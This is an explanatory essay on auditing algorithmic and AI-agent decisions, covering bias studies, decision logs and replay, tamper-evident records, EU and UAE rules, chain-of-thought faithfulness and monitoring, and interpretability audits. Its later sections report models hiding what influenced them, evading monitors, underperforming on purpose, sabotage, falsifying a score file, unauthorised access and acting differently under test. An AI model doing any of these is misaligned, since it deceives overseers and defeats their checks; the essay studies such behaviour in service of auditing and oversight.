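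"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared patients' risk scores with their later health. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified automatically for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

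The algorithm's designers had built it to predict the cost of a patient's care, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted cost well for both races. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. As a result, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need relative to white patients'.

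Obermeyer and colleagues took the result to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. In this group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at equal risk scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health, leaving everything else the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

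The researchers could repair the algorithm by giving it a different target, whereas Mullainathan writes that training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best. He also reports that the team offered health systems free help to build an unbiased replacement and that many accepted. He doesn't say how many patients got better care as a result, and the 84 per cent figure comes from a test on existing data.

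The case has since become a standard example for researchers developing ways to detect such faults. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the biased target from a sample of only 1,024 patients. The researchers already knew about the bias when they designed the method, so it may do less well on a new case.

Mullainathan's contrast between his two studies is a little too simple, because the researchers had much more access in one than in the other. Employers gave him no information, so he had to trick them. For the health study, he and his colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with the patients' medical records. Mullainathan said in his talk that it is very rare to be able to study an algorithm from the inside. An outsider without that access might have found the gap but could only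 have guessed at its cause.

### What changing one trait misses

The ombudsman's test would have found nothing wrong with the hospital algorithm. Race was not among its inputs, so there was nothing to change.

A model can discriminate without using race if it uses a proxy, which is information that tends to go with race, such as the claimant's district in the benefits office. An auditor can change the district too, but she first has to suspect that it is a proxy. There may also be many proxies, each with a small effect, and changing them all can produce a claimant who is unlikely to exist.

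The files themselves can also contain unfairness. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company where managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" in a woman's file, her bad rating stays, and a model that relies on ratings will score her just as low. They propose giving the model each worker's sex. It could then learn that ratings predict later sales for men but not for women, and ignore women's ratings. This can conflict with laws meant to stop decision-makers from considering sex.

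The philosophical paper *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (2023) discusses a similar case, in which police enter mostly Black schools but never mostly white ones. The arrest records therefore reflect where the police went as well as who broke the law. The paper argues that race affects the predictions of a model trained on such records, because racist policing shaped the data. On this view, an auditor should ask what a student's whole record would have looked like if the student had been white. She can't answer that by editing one field, because she needs evidence about how the police behaved.

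In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring whether members of one group do better than similarly qualified members of another, regardless of what the decision-maker intended or whether it considered group membership. This test works for both people and software. Obermeyer and colleagues did something close to it when they compared patients with equal scores.

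But the auditor has to decide what counts as similarly qualified, and she can make the same mistake as the designers. If Obermeyer and colleagues had checked the scores only against cost, they would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. The researchers found the bias because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

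### Hiring tests on language models

The résumé experiment is very cheap to repeat with language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked models from several developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed in signs of race and sex.

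Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate would solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that it often failed once they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial bias. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

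Newer models have since been released, and the size of the gap may be different in them. But an auditor can run the same test on any model she can send résumés to, without faxes, voicemail or months of waiting. The result also shows that she could easily reach the wrong conclusion if she tests a model under simpler conditions than the employer's. She needs the employer's actual instructions and has to repeat the test when they change.

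Karvonen and Marks also found and neutralised the patterns of activity that represented race and sex in models whose internal workings they could inspect. This reduced the gap to below 2.5 per cent in every setting they tried, and nobody can do anything similar to a hiring manager.

### Is AI held to a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that it is unfair to demand better explanations from software when people are so bad at explaining themselves. When a judge gives reasons, nobody asks what happened in her brain. We accept an explanation in terms of what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues think we should generally ask for the same kind of explanation from AI systems, and that demands to know their inner workings hold them to a standard that people could never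 meet.

The usual reply is that software decides on a larger scale and more uniformly than people do. As with the 28-day mistake, a prejudice does more harm in the benefits office's software than in one clerk. A claimant who applies again may get a fairer clerk, but the software will give the same answer. Moving to another town won't help either if the office there has bought the same product.

This is a good reason to check software more thoroughly before using it. But uniformity also makes some faults easier to find and correct, as with the hospital algorithm. Changing its target could help patients across the country, while nobody can change how every hiring manager reads a name.

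It also seems reasonable to expect more records of software decisions than of human ones, because software can produce them easily. A clerk can't record everything that influenced her, and she can't decide the same claim again without remembering her first decision. An office that chooses not to keep its model's training data has less of an excuse for incomplete records.

The double standard is harder to defend when an office is choosing between clerks and software. Suppose the clerks wrongly refuse 5 per cent of valid claims and give fluent reasons, while the software wrongly refuses 1 per cent and gives none. Rejecting the software because it gives no reasons would leave four more of every hundred people with valid claims without money they are owed. People the software refuses would still need some way to challenge the decision, and "the model scored you low" gives them very little to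 argue with.

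## Can an AI system's actions be fully recorded and replayed?

Suppose an AI agent now decides claims at the benefits office. On 2 March it prints a letter asking a claimant for proof of income, which by law he has 28 days from delivery to provide. The letter reaches him on 6 March, and his answer reaches the office 26 days later, on 1 April. The agent searches the postal company's database for the delivery date and finds nothing, so it counts from the printing date instead, gets 30 days, and refuses the claim on 3 April. The claimant complains to the ombudsman, who has to work out what went wrong.

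She can only do this if the office kept the right things.

| What to keep | What it contains in this case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The version of the language model that decided the claim, and how much randomness the office allowed it | Whether the office still uses the version that made the mistake, and which other claims that version decided |
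| Instructions | The text that told the agent how to apply the 28-day rule | Whether the office told the agent to count from printing |
| Retrieved documents | The page of the staff manual that the agent looked up | Whether the manual was wrong or out of date |
| Tool calls and results | The exact search of the postal database, and the empty result | Whether the agent looked for the delivery date at all |
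| Approvals | The name of the supervisor who confirmed the refusal, and the summary she saw | Whether she knew that the delivery date was missing |
| State of outside systems | What the postal database held on 3 April | Whether the agent could have found the date by searching differently |

The outside systems are the hardest to record, because the office doesn't own them. If the agent searches the postal company's database on 3 April and the company adds the delivery date on 5 April, an ombudsman who checks in May will find the date and may conclude that the agent ignored it. The logged search result would show that the agent didn't receive the date, but not whether a different search on 3 April would have found it. To check that, she needs the company's own history of changes.

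Real logs often hold less than this. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records each database search but not the search terms or the result, so an auditor can't reconstruct any of the searches. Gaps are also ambiguous. If the log contains no approval, nobody may have approved the refusal, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Marking the start and end of every stage might help, though Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

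A supervisor's approval means little if the summary she saw didn't mention that a date was missing. The technology publisher TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that someone approved a decision, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence behind it and what the reviewer saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, and that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't record that confusion.

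The office might also keep the agent's chain of thought, although it may not be a truthful account of why the agent acted.

### Running the claim again

With all these records, the ombudsman can try to replay the decision. A second refusal would support what the log shows. She could then add the delivery date and run the claim again to see whether the agent grants it. Replaying a decision is fairly easy with fixed-rule software, as long as the office has kept the old code and data, but it is harder with a language model.

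A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output. The office can also leave the randomness on and record the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls only the randomness in picking tokens.

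Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had given a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

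The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The ombudsman's replay can therefore produce slightly different numbers if the server is busier or quieter than it was on 3 April. The difference is usually too small to change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

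Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time. This showed that a common explanation for varying outputs, that chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, was not the main problem. A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests will also produce the same outputs. To replay the refusal on an ordinary server, though, the ombudsman would have to recreate the batch, which would probably include other people's requests.

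The company rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had done little to optimize the new code.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which slows down mainly the requests that need exact reproduction. A benefits office could use it for decisions but not for ordinary chat. Exact reproduction is therefore possible, but an office can't assume its system provides it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the same prompt can still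 produce different outputs depending on whether it is run alone or in a batch.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips can also affect a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can grow. So the office should record its hardware and software as well.

A decision can be replayed only if the model that made it is still available. Companies that sell access to language models withdraw old versions, and outsiders cannot run a version once it has been withdrawn. An office that uses AI could avoid this problem by running a model whose weights it holds, or by requiring the supplier to keep a copy.

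The outside world also changes. In a replay, the agent would search the postal database again and this time find the delivery date. The ombudsman can give the agent the recorded results instead, which also stops it from sending the claimant a second letter. But if the agent makes a search it didn't make the first time, the log won't contain the result.

### How often would it refuse?

An exact replay can confirm that this system, with these inputs, produces the refusal. It can't show whether the refusal was typical. For that, the ombudsman has to leave the randomness on and run the claim many times. Suppose the agent refuses it in 48 of 400 runs, or 12 per cent. The margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

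*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03*

Here *p* is the refusal rate and *n* is the number of runs. The true rate is probably between 9 and 15 per cent, so the agent would usually have granted the claim it refused.

These reruns don't establish what happened on 3 April, and they can't rule out rare failures. If the agent had granted the claim in all 400 runs, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 similar claims would produce about 750 refusals.

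*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for studying the spread of a model's outputs instead of forcing it to give one fixed answer. An auditor has reason to want both, because setting the temperature to zero makes a decision easier to repeat but can hide how close it was. If an agent would refuse a claim just over half the time at a higher temperature, its decision at zero could look as clear-cut as its decision on a claim it would always refuse.

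### Has anyone changed the log?

Once the complaint arrives, someone at the office might be tempted to edit the log, perhaps by adding an approval that the supervisor never gave. A hash chain can expose this. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

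*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i*, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. Suppose the refusal is record 500 and the log has since grown to 9,000 records. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of record 501, and so on up to record 9,000.

Anyone can use the hash function, so a forger could recalculate all the later fingerprints. To detect this, someone outside the office needs a copy of a fingerprint. If the office sends the ombudsman the latest one every evening, she can later recalculate the chain from the beginning and compare the result with her copy. If they match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records that the fingerprint covers since she received it.

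Digital signatures offer further protection, because they let an outsider check who vouched for a record. Nian and colleagues treat signed records as the strongest level of integrity. But an office that holds the signing key can also sign a forged log.

McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments need records signed at each step, which auditors can verify without relying on the agent's supplier. McMullen runs a company that builds security infrastructure for agents, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the article gives a good example. In September 2026 an Australian government agency learned from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to infrastructure behind the agency's statistics portal.

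A hash chain can't show that the log is complete or that its records are true. If the agent emails the claimant from an account that the log doesn't cover, the chain stays intact. If the software writes "supervisor approved" without asking the supervisor, the chain protects that entry just as it would a true one.

### Logging before the agent acts

An office can make missing records less likely by forcing every action through a gateway that logs it first. Nian and colleagues tested one such gateway, called Aegis. When an agent tries to use a tool, Aegis checks the request against a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the request and the outcome.

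Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but also flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. At that rate, if the benefits agent made five requests per claim, about 6,000 harmless requests would be held up each year. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, so speed is not a good reason to do without such records. Aegis was weaker at tracing responsibility, because it recorded which agent made a request but not the full chain of people and agents who had passed on the task.

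Nian and colleagues also report that a scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects found 617 security problems. The scanner rated 44 per cent of them critical, and almost two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues infer that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan counted security flaws, not missing log entries, and a badly secured tool might still log every request.

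Another of their methods tries to identify which agent did what after the logs are lost. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, it traced 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, its accuracy was only 22 to 24 per cent. The method can't show whether anyone broke a rule or changed the text.

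The researchers developed all three tools themselves and have not yet used them together to audit one working system from start to finish. Their framework also covers only rules that a program can check, such as a ban on refusing claims without a supervisor's approval, and can't determine whether a refusal was reasonable.

### What the rules require

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their consensus came with ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it runs and afterwards.

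Under this principle, developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans that the agent rejected. Organisations that use agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their records consistent. The principle is guidance, not law, and it does not specify who counts as an authorised party.

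The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but the requirement doesn't apply yet. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article requires traceability appropriate to their purpose. The benefits office might therefore claim to comply without recording which page of the manual its agent used.

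The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Software that applies only rules written by people may fall outside this definition, even if it wrongly refuses thousands of claims.

Article 19 (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. Article 26 puts a matching duty on organisations that use these systems, such as the benefits office. Six months is short for an audit, since the typical fraud in ACFE's survey had lasted 12 months when someone detected it. The office might be free to delete the log of the claimant's refusal in early October. Keeping all the logs for longer could conflict with European privacy law, which limits how much personal data organisations may hold.

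The duties for high-risk systems were generally due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

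Public authorities may have longer to comply for systems already on the market. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts the deadline for systems meant for public authorities at August 2030. A benefits agent deployed in 2026 could therefore run for several years before the Act required it to keep logs.

### The control tower in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates wants to connect its government's AI agents to one central log. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a target to move half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years. On 14 October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that every federal AI agent must connect to an "agent control tower".

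According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he said that the tower logs every action and "thought" of each agent, and that AI systems and people continuously audit the agents to make sure they stay within their authority. He suggested that this was the first public mention of the tower, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026).

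The state news agency, WAM, reports in *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) that Al Olama described the tower as already existing. The work it oversees seems fairly modest so far. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reports that the government launched the first agents in May for tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support. They mostly help staff do their jobs. A later report, Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, says that the first phase of the wider project consisted of training officials and choosing which services to automate, and that some projects are due to go ahead in the next phase.

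Most of the public evidence that the tower works is the minister's own description. In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, the consultant Aben Pagar says that many governance frameworks in the Gulf are well developed as strategy but less so in daily operations. If agents can't act without connecting to the tower, its log should have fewer gaps than separate logs in every ministry. But the government runs both the agents and the tower, so a citizen challenging a decision would still need someone independent with a right to see the log.

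For now, the UAE doesn't intend to let agents decide cases like the refused benefits claim. Al Olama said about 30 per cent of government services are too risky for AI, and that no agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood.

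## Do the records show why the system acted?

The log of the refused claim shows that the agent found no delivery date and counted from the printing date. It doesn't show why the agent did that instead of asking a supervisor. Suppose the office had also told it to clear a backlog by the end of April. The agent may have misread the rule, or it may have used the missing date as an excuse to close the case. The ombudsman would like to know which, because a misreading probably affects only claims with missing dates, while a habit of closing cases quickly could affect all of them.

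With fixed-rule software, she could find the line of code that starts the count, but a language model has no such line. It turns the claim into a refusal by multiplying and adding billions of numbers that it learned in training, and the same numbers produce all its other answers. The office can store all of these numbers, along with every input and output, but she still can't look up the reason for the refusal, which is what people mean when they call a model opaque.

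In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system is the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limits of the transparency ideal, and ask whether anyone can open a "black box" and whether opening it would ever be enough. In the six steps of an audit, publishing a model's weights helps an auditor to obtain the record, but not to understand it or to get anything corrected. The same is true when a ministry publishes 10,000 pages of minutes, although a patient reader can at least understand each page.

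### Testing a model's explanation

The model's chain of thought may give a reason for its decision. For the refused claim, it might include the lack of a delivery record, a count of 30 days from the printing date and the conclusion that the reply was late. But the model produces this text in the same way as it produces the letter to the claimant, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the calculation behind the refusal. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes the calculation that led to the decision.

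They can't compare the text with the calculation directly, so they use hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The result is a rate:

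*faithfulness rate = changed answers where the model acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint*

If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

Anthropic published the best-known results of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six types of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that study acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hint for lack of space. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

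Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hints in 70 per cent of these cases. The rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

The difference between the two studies does not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both, and it scored 75 per cent in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as acknowledging a hint. The judging method also affected the results, with two methods giving rates of 68 and 99 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. An auditor who reads that a model is "90 per cent faithful" should therefore ask how the testers measured faithfulness.

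The type of hint also made a large difference. The models acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but a professor's opinion only 54 per cent, and a statement that they had given the same answer before only 36 per cent. This is a problem for the ombudsman, because the influences on a benefits decision are mostly of the more ordinary kind. An old note in the file that calls the claimant unreliable might sway the agent without appearing in its reasoning, as race and sex swayed the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

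Young also did a rough keyword search, which found acknowledgements of the hint in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers. An office that keeps the final answers but deletes the chains of thought would lose most of these acknowledgements.

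*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even when no artificial hints were planted. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. The ombudsman could test the benefits agent for this by asking, in separate runs, whether the reply arrived on time and whether it arrived late. If the agent often answers yes to both, its arguments probably don't produce its answers. In the study, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

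### Can a monitor still catch misconduct?

A chain of thought can leave things out and still expose a plan to cheat, so some researchers care less about faithfulness than about monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for relying on monitorability, with caution. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

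They argue partly from how language models work. Nearly all the leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. If a task needs a long series of steps, each building on the last, some of that reasoning has to pass through the text. The model could in principle use words in a private code, but it learned them from human writing and by default uses them much as people do.

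Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done silently. Researchers have caught models misbehaving because their written reasoning included phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable, since a model could lose it.

If they are right, a chain of thought is better evidence of a complicated scheme than of a simple mistake. Counting from the wrong date takes hardly any reasoning, so the real cause of the refusal may never appear in the text. Hiding thousands of wrongful refusals from the ombudsman for a year would take a lot of reasoning, and some of it would probably appear there.

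Korbak and colleagues warn that a model's chain of thought may not remain a useful record of its reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep it readable. New designs may let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers may also train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, which could make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

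That last danger creates a problem for auditors. If regulators or customers punish a company whenever its model writes something alarming, the company has a reason to train the model to write more pleasantly, which could hide the misconduct without stopping it. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain of thought, because showing it could create this pressure.

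They do recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive method in which another language model rates legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Neither measure would detect a model that writes a clear and complete argument for a decision it made on other grounds.

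In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that monitorability had fallen in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors catching it. OpenAI calls the decline "substantial" in the model's system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

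OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that long reasoning has to go through the text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That may well be a real improvement, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that left out incriminating details would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

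The model's design caused a separate argument. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing the next token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Both men contributed to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which had warned about such designs.

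### Looking inside the model

OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. One option is interpretability, which examines the model's internal activity. Such techniques are hard to test on a real system because nobody has a list of its faults to check the findings against. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether someone else can find it.

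In a 2025 game, Anthropic researchers planted a fault in a language model by giving it a strange objective. Developers often train language models with reward models, which are programs that score their answers. The researchers taught their model that these programs had a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to cater to the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams then tried to discover the objective, some with black-box access and some with white-box access.

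Other researchers have since used the same model to test a newer technique. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which finds words that a model is ready to say but may never write. They measure how small changes in the model's activity at one layer affect its final layer, now and later in the text, and average the result over 1,000 texts. Leaving out two rescaling steps, the calculation is:

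*word scores = W × J × h*

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one point, *J* is the average effect of changes in those numbers on the final layer, and *W* turns the final layer into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are a rough guide to the concepts the model is using then.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The pattern therefore helped produce Claude's answer, and nobody could have established that from a log.

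When the researchers applied the lens to the model from the 2025 game, its top words included "reward" and "bias" even for harmless questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. An older technique, the logit lens, didn't find the words in either of the places where the researchers might have hoped to see them.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. An ordinary log would contain the edit but not these words, which suggest the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible.

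However, they only suggest it. "Manipulation" can also be a neutral term for handling data, and the lens lists words without showing how they relate to each other. It also works best for concepts with a one-token name, and some of its lists make no sense.

A more serious limit is that much of a model's processing doesn't involve these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Writing Spanish is so well practised that it doesn't need the part of the model that the lens can read. If a developer trained an agent on millions of benefits claims, a bad habit might become automatic in the same way and not show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring these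 patterns is sufficient.

Anthropic was mostly studying its own models, so its findings call for some caution. But it invited outside commentary, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### Automated auditors

Few people can do this kind of work by hand, so researchers are also testing whether AI agents can audit other models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models to practise on, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent questions the model over many turns, using tools the researchers provide, and then guesses the behaviour. The agents did best with black-box tools that helped them question the model from outside, rather than with tools for looking inside it.

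*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports similarly disappointing results for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles gave investigating agents no clear advantage.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result from internal inspection. The researchers gave models from two families, Mistral and Qwen, hidden objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They looked for internal features that were more active when the model was pursuing the objective than when it wasn't. In all six runs, the feature that matched the hidden objective ranked first. But the researchers already knew which prompts would trigger the behaviour and used them for the comparison, whereas an auditor who doesn't know that a model promotes desserts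 wouldn't know to ask it about them.

All of these experiments use planted faults, usually created with a small amount of extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how researchers plant the faults, and that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. So it is too early to say how much white-box access adds to an audit in practice. For now, an auditor who has it should probably still spend much of her time asking the model well-chosen questions.

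### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes questioning them less effective. The case for testing AI systems systematically depends on their behaviour in tests being representative of their behaviour in ordinary work.

Suppose the benefits agent wrongly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims in its normal work but only 1 per cent when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 per cent of the ombudsman's test claims. She will measure an error rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 per cent. Running 100,000 test claims instead of 1,000 would reduce random error but not this bias, so she would become more confident in the wrong number.

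Fixed-rule software doesn't have this problem unless someone has programmed it to detect tests, and a simple scoring model is unlikely to have it either. The case for systematic testing is therefore strongest for these older kinds of system. When she tests an agent, the ombudsman is partly in the same position as the researchers who sent out invented résumés and had to keep employers from noticing. But her counterfactual tests start from real claims, which should be harder to recognise than invented ones. She can also have people review a sample of the agent's real decisions and check whether the error rate matches the one in her tests.

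### Questioning the clerk instead

Nobody can look inside a clerk's mind, and her account of her reasons may be wrong even if it is sincere. A model's chain of thought that mentions the real influence on a decision 70 per cent of the time might compare quite well with the clerk's account, although no one has given clerks and models the same test.

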